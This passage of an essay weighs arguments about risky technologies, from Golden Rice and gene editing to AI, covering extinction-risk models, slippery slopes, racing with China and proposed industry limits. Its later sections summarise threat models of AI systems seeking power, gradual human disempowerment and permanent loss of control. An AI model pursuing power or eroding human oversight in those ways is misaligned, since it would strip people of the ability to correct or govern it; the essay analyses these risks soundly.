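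Vitamin A capsules were also an alternative to the rice. In a column for Project Syndicate, Bjørn Lomborg put the cost of saving a life in India at 4,300 dollars with supplements, 2,700 with fortified food and 100 with Golden Rice. The first two figures are for existing programmes, while the third was a forecast for a crop that no farmer was growing. Still, the existing programmes had not solved the problem. According to *Philippines approves Golden Rice for direct use as food and feed*, from the International Rice Research Institute, which helped to develop the rice, the share of young Filipino children with vitamin A deficiency rose from 15.2 per cent in 2008 to 20.4 per cent in 2013.

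### The Philippine approval and the court

The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021, according to USDA's *Philippines First in World to Approve Golden Rice for Propagation* (2021). Farmers had grown only limited amounts when Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others sued the government.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) ruled for the opponents. The judges cited conflicting scientific views about the risks, which opponents could find for almost any new crop. Their more specific objection was that officials, by their own admission, did no independent monitoring, and that the planting permits never expired. The judges wanted to restrain the work until regulators had a better system. This is an argument for going more slowly, and regulators could answer it by monitoring the fields.

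PhilRice, the state institute that developed the rice with IRRI, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. In December 2025 the court was still considering the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The delay since April 2024 is therefore much easier to attribute to opponents than the delay before 2012.

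The dispute has since resumed over another crop. ISAAA promotes biotech crops, and its *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Philippine regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc for planting in April 2026. MASIPAG answered that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling wages, and needs social measures, not "techno-fixes" (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026)). But a government can raise wages and improve rice at the same time, and a child who lacks iron now may be grown up before wages rise.

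### The case for AI at its best

Dario Amodei made the fullest case for AI's benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He argued that much progress in biology comes from a few powerful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that more talented researchers would produce such tools sooner, since many could have been invented years earlier. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten, even though cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time. Unlike Bond, he described a mechanism and its limits. He wrote that he concentrates on the risks because they are the obstacle to this future.

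In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen went further and called deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had slowed it, "a form of murder". The accusation is fair only if AI would have prevented those deaths, which Andreessen did not show. Nordmann found the same mistake in enthusiasts for stopping ageing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends speed more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die anyway. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On these figures, building it would raise average life expectancy even if it had up to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

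Bostrom does not recommend taking such a chance without preparation. When he includes safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, the best course in his model is often to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full use. The 97 per cent figure also depends on superintelligence ending ageing, which nobody has shown it could do, and on counting only people who are already alive.

### Jones's model

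The economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains.

If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *T* the number of years, the chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT). Society chooses *T* to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by welfare. It should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, which is 10 times with these numbers. Estimates of the current value for the United States are about 6 times, and it rises as people get richer. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, society should never start, because the stopping point would be 5 times,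 which it has already passed.

With a risk of 1 per cent, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by *γ*.

| *γ* | What each doubling of consumption adds to welfare | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
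| 3 | A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Many economists think values of 2 or more are realistic. A second car adds less to a person's welfare than the first, and no number of cars would compensate for dying. At a value of 2, even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to present welfare, so it could not justify a risk of death above one in seven. At a value of 3, the limit is one in thirteen.

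Jones then assumed that AI could also lengthen lives. If it halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to roughly 25 to 30 per cent, even at the higher values of *γ*, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra goods do. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends much more on medical gains than on wealth. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If he meant extinction, that risk would be far too high for wealth alone and just about acceptable if AI halved the death rate.

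In the simple model the yearly risk is fixed, so waiting never makes AI safer. In a separate paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considered spending money to reduce the risk. From what Americans will pay to avoid other dangers, he calculated that the average person should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. If money or time can reduce the danger from AI, a safer path may be better even when the benefits of the fast one outweigh its risk.

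### Losses that nobody can recover

Averages are a good guide for an insurer with thousands of policies, because gains on some cover losses on others, but a poor guide to a gamble that could lose everything. If gamblers repeatedly stake all their money on a bet with a 90 per cent chance of doubling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, each bet multiplies the expected value by 1.8. After 20 bets, the average gambler has about 127,000 times the original stake, but only about 12 in every 100 still have any money. Humanity is like a single gambler, with no others whose winnings could make up for its loss.

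An irreversible choice also removes the chance to change course after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has value when one option is permanent and better information is on the way. A government that postpones a dam can still build it next year, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded.

Refusing a technology can have irreversible effects too. Wesseler and Zilberman used Arrow and Fisher's reasoning in their model and counted about three-quarters of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible, because a child who has died or gone blind gains nothing from later approval. The same holds for a cancer patient who dies a year before the cure, even if waiting was called the cautious option.

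About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. By a rough calculation that counts only people now alive, delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The real threshold is probably lower, since no technology reaches everyone at once. Golden Rice, for example, took 22 years to get from a prototype to its first planting permit.

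People who survive a mistaken delay can still change course, but extinction leaves nobody to do so and prevents all future lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His later argument for speed counts only people now living. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whether to count future people, and forecasts can't settle that.

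### Promises and warnings by the same rule

The table gives verdicts on seven promises from the three earlier debates.

| Technology | Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Bacteria will make human insulin | Borne out: on sale since 1982 |
| Recombinant DNA | Cereals will make their own nitrogen fertiliser | Not borne out after 50 years |
| GM crops | Farmers will spray less insecticide | Borne out for Bt crops |
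| GM crops | Faster-growing yields will feed the world | Not borne out |
| GM crops | Golden Rice will save a million children a year | Not borne out: farmers have hardly grown it |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny particles will carry medicines into the body | Borne out: cancer drugs and Covid-19 vaccines |
| Nanotechnology | It will end disease and hunger | Not borne out |

Three of these seven promises came true. Of the sixteen fears about the same technologies, five came true, one came true in another form, four did not come true, and six remain unresolved. A different selection would give different totals, so these figures do not show that either side was more reliable. The promises that came true described a product and how to make it, while most of the failed ones described a large human problem that the technology was supposed to solve.

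Opposition can also make a promise look false by keeping a technology from being used, just as precaution can make a warning look false by preventing the harm. Golden Rice might have worked if more farmers had grown it. But it could no longer save a million lives a year, because vitamin A deficiency now kills far fewer children than that.

People who said that the benefits of recombinant DNA research outweighed the risks were right about its civilian uses, and the same is probably true of the GM crops and nanomaterials now on sale. But makers of harmful products have said it too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) counts leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies". In 1925 an executive of the company that sold the lead additive called it an "apparent gift of God" because it stopped engines knocking, although engineers already knew that alcohol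 did so too.

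## Slippery slope arguments

A slippery slope argument is a case for refusing a technology that may be worth having in itself, because accepting it would make something much worse more likely. The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, applied the term to any case where a decision you might welcome makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. You may trust yourself to draw the line in the right place and still doubt that future voters, judges or companies will.

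The philosopher Douglas Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, used a stricter definition with six premises:

1. Someone is considering a first step.
2. That step would lead to another, and so on through a sequence.
3. The sequence passes through a grey zone with no clear edges.
4. Until some point in the grey zone, the person can still stop.
5. After that point, the person cannot.
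6. The sequence ends in catastrophe.

Walton's example is a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin even once. She could stop at first, but nobody can tell her in advance which dose will make her an addict. A warning without this grey zone and loss of control is an ordinary argument from bad consequences, such as "legal cannabis will cause more lung disease." The warning that "legal cannabis will soften attitudes until heroin is legal too" may be a slippery slope argument.

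### Causes, precedents and blurred lines

In a causal slope, each step brings about the next, as when tolerance to a drug leads to larger doses. In a precedent slope, people who allow one case must allow similar ones or be inconsistent. Justice Brennan used a precedent slope in the 1989 US Supreme Court decision protecting flag burning, when he asked whether a government that could ban burning the national flag could also ban burning state flags or copies of the Constitution.

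The logical version relies on vagueness. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that no number of removals could destroy it. Similarly, if no small change to an embryo makes a moral difference, there seems to be nowhere to stop. But people can set a workable limit even where a boundary is vague. Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The exact day is partly arbitrary, and some scientists now want to extend the limit, but it has held so far.

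Vagueness still affects what people accept. In the experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that people were more likely to put the two ends of a slope in the same category when the ends were more alike. Accepting one case can thus move the category's boundary for the next.

### How one decision changes the next

Volokh wanted to replace the slippery slope metaphor with mechanisms that people could examine one at a time. Most of his examples come from American disputes over guns and marijuana.

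| Mechanism | What the first decision does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Pays for something that the second decision needs | A gun register tells the police which houses to search if guns are later banned |
| Changed attitudes | Leads people to think that what the law does is right | Registration makes owning a gun look like a privilege |
| Tolerance of small changes | Seems too minor to fight | Many small limits add up to something close to a ban |
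| Political power | Strengthens or weakens a group that votes or lobbies | Legal marijuana creates an industry that wants to advertise |
| Political momentum | Makes the winners look strong | Supporters of gun control expected more victories after one in Congress in 1991 |
| Need for enforcement | Creates a rule that people then break openly | A lightly enforced marijuana ban leads to intrusive searches |

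Advocates sometimes admit that they are counting on a slippery slope. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on Volokh's blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban guns altogether. Krauthammer called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" but valued it because it would get the public used to regulation.

Volokh also explained when slopes are unlikely. If voters had unlimited time and consistent preferences, an unpopular second step would stay unpopular regardless of the first. Real voters are busy and rely on rules of thumb, so slippage is more common than it would be under those conditions, though far from certain. For gun registration, Volokh thought only the mechanisms that make confiscation cheaper or legally easier were fairly plausible.

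The philosopher Hugh LaFollette accepts in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that some slippery slope arguments are cogent, but thinks people should avoid them in moral and political debate because they mainly serve to defend the status quo by making people fear change. That is a reason for suspicion, but opponents of regulation and opponents of technology both use these arguments, and asking how the first step would lead to the feared outcome is an effective reply to either.

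### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a critic names five steps between a harmless decision and a disaster and thinks each is 80 per cent likely. The chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, though the disaster may sound probable.

This calculation is correct only if each figure is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. If 80 per cent is the chance of each step considered alone, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if one cause governs them all, such as a regulator who will either permit everything or permit nothing. It is zero if one step or another always fails, even if it is not always the same one. Multiplying the separate chances can therefore give a result that is too high or too low.

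Disaster can also come by other routes. If the five-step chain has a 33 per cent chance of ending in disaster and an unrelated route has a 20 per cent chance, the total danger is 46 per cent. Someone who reports only the chain understates the danger. But the first step adds only 26 points, because the other 20 would remain without it, and the person deciding whether to take that step needs to know the 26. A critic who blames the first step for the whole 46 per cent exaggerates the case against it.

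### From recombinant DNA to engineered humans

In 1975, the Asilomar organisers kept human genetic engineering off their agenda. That year Robert Sinsheimer asked whether people really wanted to take control of their own evolution. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote in a letter to Science the next year that "you cannot recall a new form of life". In a 1987 Nature article titled "Engineering a molecular nightmare", he attacked experiments on human embryos.

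Biologists have since taken most of the steps that the critics feared. Doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990, changing only the patient's body cells. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their descendants could inherit the changes.

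Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium, was one of 18 scientists and ethicists who asked in 2019 for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The birth of the twins therefore led to stricter rules, the opposite of a slippery slope. Some pressure towards looser rules remains, since American start-ups have raised money to research embryo editing.

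The sociologist John Evans recounts that the debate over human genetic modification began around 1960 with eugenicists who openly hoped to make people healthier, more intelligent and more virtuous, rather than with a modest proposal. A later consensus allowed doctors to treat a patient's body cells but not to make changes that children would inherit. Scientists kept to that limit for decades until one broke it, and most of his colleagues still defend it.

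Recombinant DNA raised the chance of engineered babies, because later gene-editing methods grew out of it. But people can also choose their children's traits without changing a gene. Some American companies test embryos created by IVF (fertilisation outside the body) and rank them by predicted disease risk, and at least one has offered predictions of intelligence. Stopping gene editing would not have prevented this.

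A more specific slope argument concerned Britain's decision in February 2015 to let doctors use healthy mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, from a donor's egg. Critics called it the first step towards "designer babies". The Economist answered that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton judged the exchange a stalemate because the critics had not described the steps in between. In 2025 doctors reported the first eight British children born by the method. The law still forbids implanting embryos whose genes in the cell nucleus have been edited, so the predicted slide had not happened after ten years.

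### From the first GM crops to later ones

A causal slope can operate without anyone persuading voters. Once weeds in the first herbicide-tolerant crops had become resistant to glyphosate, seed companies sold crops that also survived dicamba or 2,4-D, two older weedkillers. Dicamba drifts easily, and in 2017, the first season in which American farmers could legally spray it over the new soybeans, it damaged an estimated 1.5 million hectares of soybeans that could not tolerate it. Some neighbouring farmers then bought tolerant seed to protect their own crops, which made spraying more common. American courts cancelled the approvals for this use in 2020 and again in 2024.

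The broader prediction, that accepting one GM food would soon mean accepting all of them, did badly. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004 because American farmers feared losing export customers. Regulators approved a fast-growing GM salmon in 2015, but the company that farmed it stopped within ten years. Weeds drove the herbicide slope by evolving resistance, but the broader slope depended on shoppers and farmers, who could still refuse GM products.

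### Morals that adapt

Promoters reply that people will get used to a technology that shocks them now, as they did to IVF. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that making test-tube babies was against God's will. Since Louise Brown's birth in 1978, IVF has produced more than ten million children, and in a 2024 Gallup poll 82 per cent of Americans called it morally acceptable.

People who make this habituation argument and people who make the slippery slope argument both expect acceptance to spread, but they disagree about whether to welcome it. Leon Kass correctly warned in the 1970s that IVF would lead to experiments on embryos and to selection among them. Supporters of IVF can reply that many couples have children as a result and that selection mainly spares families serious disease. The change in opinion doesn't show which side is right, because people can also get used to harmful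 things, as they did to smoking on aeroplanes.

People do not always come to accept a new technology. Scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, but in a 2024 poll only about one American in ten approved of cloning humans. Only about half thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF. Promoters who cite only IVF are choosing the example that suits them. Asking why people changed their minds is more useful. With IVF, parents could see healthy children who looked like anyone else's, and opponents' fears about the children's health mostly did not come true.

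### From convenient delegation to loss of influence

Much of the worry about AI concerns decisions that seem sensible one at a time. A company lets AI choose its suppliers to save money, and an official lets it draft a law to save time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices could leave humanity permanently without influence, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

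One slippery slope argument about AI starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better, firms and states that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not. Institutions will then have less reason to respond to what people want.

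Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop the process. Citizens could ask the state to tax AI and share the proceeds, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies enriched by AI could lobby for looser rules. In Volokh's terms these are slopes of political power, because each step weakens the people who would resist the next.

| Link | Evidence so far |
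|---|---|
| People hand judgments to AI because it is convenient | Good, though most examples are minor |
| Those who keep humans in charge lose to rivals | Plausible, but nobody has measured it across whole economies |
| Institutions that need people less serve them less | Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, which researchers dispute |
| Influence lost in one area spreads to others | Familiar from business, as when tobacco companies lobbied against public health |
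| People cannot reverse the loss | None |

The best data concern the first link. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

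Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which is evidence of a cause, since companies often train AI on what users like. But the mix of people who send ratings may have changed, and the researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual harm. Two of the four researchers also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. A person letting a chatbot write love letters is also very different from a government ignoring its citizens.

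Oil is the closest comparison for the third link. A government funded by oil needs little tax revenue and can more easily ignore the public. However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, and political scientists disagree about how much oil causes autocracy elsewhere. If the comparison holds, institutions that are already strong may survive the loss of taxpayers' leverage.

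The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People organise, go on strike, elect different governments and turn against technologies, so he expects conflict and reversals instead of a smooth slide. The reaction to the gene-edited babies fits his view. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as AI spreads, but no one has tested this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the narrower point that delegation alone does not prove permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. Walton's premise about losing control is therefore the weakest, and the one most worth testing.

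### From a modest rule to stagnation or surveillance

Opponents of AI regulation make the opposite slippery slope argument, that limited rules would lead to much stricter ones. In their account, a government first pauses the training of the largest models or requires their developers to report to it. Methods then improve until smaller computers can train equally capable models, so officials lower the threshold at which the rules apply. To enforce the new threshold, they need to know who owns powerful chips and how the owners use them. Eventually the state monitors ordinary computers, or the temporary pause becomes permanent.

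Volokh's account of enforcement explains why people might accept surveillance they dislike. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), he imagines voters who would prefer marijuana to be legal but would rather see a ban harshly enforced than widely ignored. Voters with mild doubts about an AI pause might also prefer harsh enforcement if a few companies openly broke it.

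There is good evidence for the technical link. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level was halving about every eight months, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. There is some evidence for the next link too, since American legislators proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips be able to report their location. They wanted this to enforce export limits, though, so chip tracking may arrive without any pause.

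The evidence that temporary limits become permanent is mixed. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months, and the rules that replaced it were gradually loosened. A 2023 US executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it. European limits on GM crops lasted longer. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, while governments demanded stricter rules. Approvals for import then resumed, but in 2025 the only GM crop that EU farmers grew was a Bt maize approved in 1998. Scientists had wanted the recombinant DNA rules relaxed, and research results reassured the public. European farmers had less support, and shoppers saw little benefit in GM crops.

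Fear of a slippery slope can block a good decision, because people who would accept a modest measure oppose it when they do not trust others to stop there. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. One remedy is a limit that is hard to remove, such as a constitutional right. An expiry date is a weaker limit, as the US Congress showed when it made several surveillance powers it granted in 2001 temporary, then renewed them repeatedly and let them lapse only in 2020.

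### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Not every argument with several steps is a slippery slope. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke one fear about AI into six premises that would all have to come true by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
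|---|---|---|
| Companies can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power than flawed ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
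| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Each of Carlsmith's premises is assessed on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, but the earlier ones need not cause the later ones. Strong incentives to build AI, for example, do not make it hard to build safely. Carlsmith also did not argue that people should refuse a harmless first step because it would weaken their resistance later. *Gradual Disempowerment* is much closer to a slippery slope argument, because each decision to delegate changes the conditions for the next one. It also describes a route that Carlsmith's chain leaves out, in which no AI system needs to seek power.

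Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10 per cent in 2022. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought even figures of that size far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave the three premises of one version of the argument probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He suspected that this was still too low, partly because of what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People who divide an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, without fully imagining a world in which the earlier stages have already happened, so the product comes out small whatever the event is.

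He also named ways to reach catastrophe outside the chain. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system, even one that did not look attractive to use. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe needs all six conditions, with Soares's view that any one of several would be enough.

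Carlsmith and Soares mainly disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people would correct their mistakes in time. The number of stages does not explain most of the gap between their estimates, since Carlsmith also reached about 5 per cent with the three-premise version. The objection about missing routes applies to any chain, including one that ends well. Someone could list six things that must go right with AI, give each 65 per cent, and conclude that the chance of a good outcome is under 8 per cent. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the chances of disaster and of no disaster separately. If the two figures are 5 and 8 per cent, routes that account for the other 87 are missing.

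## "It cannot be stopped" and "we can stop it later"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, saying that people would notice and turn the computers off. Five years later a US government commission that he chaired warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and urged Americans to win the competition. Schmidt's earlier argument was that people can stop AI when they need to, but the commission's warning implies that they cannot stop now, because a rival would carry on.

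Both claims can be true, since a government may be able to switch off its own computers but not its rival's. But each weakens the other, because a government afraid of falling behind has a strong reason to leave its computers running.

### "If we do not build it, others will"

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people decide. Few people defend it in that pure form. The usual version blames competition:

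1. If we do not build the technology, someone else will.
2. They will do it about as soon.
3. The result will be at least as bad in their hands as in ours.
4. So holding back would prevent no harm.
5. Therefore we may as well build it.

The first three statements are predictions, which evidence can support or refute. The last uses those predictions as an excuse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it, so his refusal would not reduce the number of weapons. Many people think he would still be justified in refusing, because he is responsible for his own work in a way that he is not responsible for his rival's.

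People who argue that a technology cannot be stopped often don't consider whether refusing to build it would still help. A refusal that delays a dangerous technology by two years does some good if people use the time to prepare. Most of those making the argument also stand to gain from building, and would probably say rivals were close behind even if they were not.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that nobody built a dangerous system, but neither wants to be the only one to hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for one laboratory, in invented units.

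| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We build | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A laboratory that puts the chance at 60 per cent will hold back. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, it will build, and so will a rival that has heard the same talk.

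If being the only builder were worth 4 instead of 2, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Reassuring each other would then achieve nothing, and the laboratories would need an enforceable agreement. Much of the argument about AI is over which of these situations companies and governments are in.

### Technologies that people held back

Everyone obeyed the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. Grace attributes this partly to the cooperation of funding bodies and the small size of the field, which let rivals know what the others were doing. The pause was also short, so nobody gave up much by keeping to it.

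Secret work was different. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run that programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American announcement. "Others will do it" was true in this case, partly because the Soviets thought the Americans were still doing it. But the United States, which still had nuclear weapons, does not seem to have suffered from its decision.

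After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many people thought a cloned baby was only a matter of time. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human, and in 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, yet nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Few people want a clone, and the method is dangerous for the child. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

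Others did go ahead with GM wheat, but much later. Monsanto gave up its variety in 2004, and Argentina approved a drought-tolerant one in 2020, but full sales began only after Brazil had agreed to import the flour. Competition favoured restraint in this case, because exporters who moved first risked losing their customers.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for more such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The three cases it has investigated appear in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

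| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
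| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics rules slowed the research |

These cases refute the claim that nobody ever resists a profitable technology, but they cannot show how often people do, because the group went looking for examples of restraint. The temptation was also weaker than the sums suggest, since a country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. And none of the three gives a country power over its neighbours, as a weapon does. Restraint can also be a mistake. If the figures are roughly right, a great many people died because of caution about vaccine trials.

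### The race with China

In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump made the race argument, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Democrats use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties who want to beat China, and describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against regulating AI.

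It is uncertain whether China is running the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denied that a race to human-level AI had begun. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a race largely a fiction, promoted in the West by people who stand to profit from it. On this view, the real race is between American companies.

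The lack of public signs is only moderate evidence, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. Profit does not explain all the talk of a race either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recounts private conversations in which President Biden's senior advisers were blunter about beating China than in public, so they apparently believed in the race. Even a sincere belief can be self-fulfilling, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. China also has its own AI rules, as Garekar notes, so it is not an unrestrained rival.

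"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the winner controls the AI. If the danger is that a hostile government will misuse it, who builds it first matters a great deal. If the danger is misalignment, an American system that nobody can control is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and racing makes both more likely. Someone weighing both dangers has to consider the size of the lead, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead.

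Amodei reasons in roughly this way. He wants democratic countries to slow down together, keep advanced chips from China and seek an agreement with its government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei makes both claims in the same essay. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also says that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The two claims are consistent if one company can stop but the whole industry cannot. But by his own argument other developers would carry on, so stopping would do more to keep Anthropic from contributing to the harm than to protect the public from it.

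### Limits that rivals would share

An agreed limit could solve this problem, because nobody would have to stop alone. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on a shared measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that on average gives the correct next word one chance in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower scores. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

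A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposes limits on how far it may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Downes (2026), in his commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

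That criticism is too harsh as a general rule. The recombinant DNA guidelines also loosened as evidence came in, but they restrained people in the meantime. The criticism is fair for a limit without a number, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

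The measure has problems too. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the perplexity score covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code, so a limit on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage.

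Karpf objects to letting the companies write the rules. He denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable, and he notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a possible market of 30 trillion dollars. Amodei's answer is to have independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. He has since proposed legislation that would require this and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

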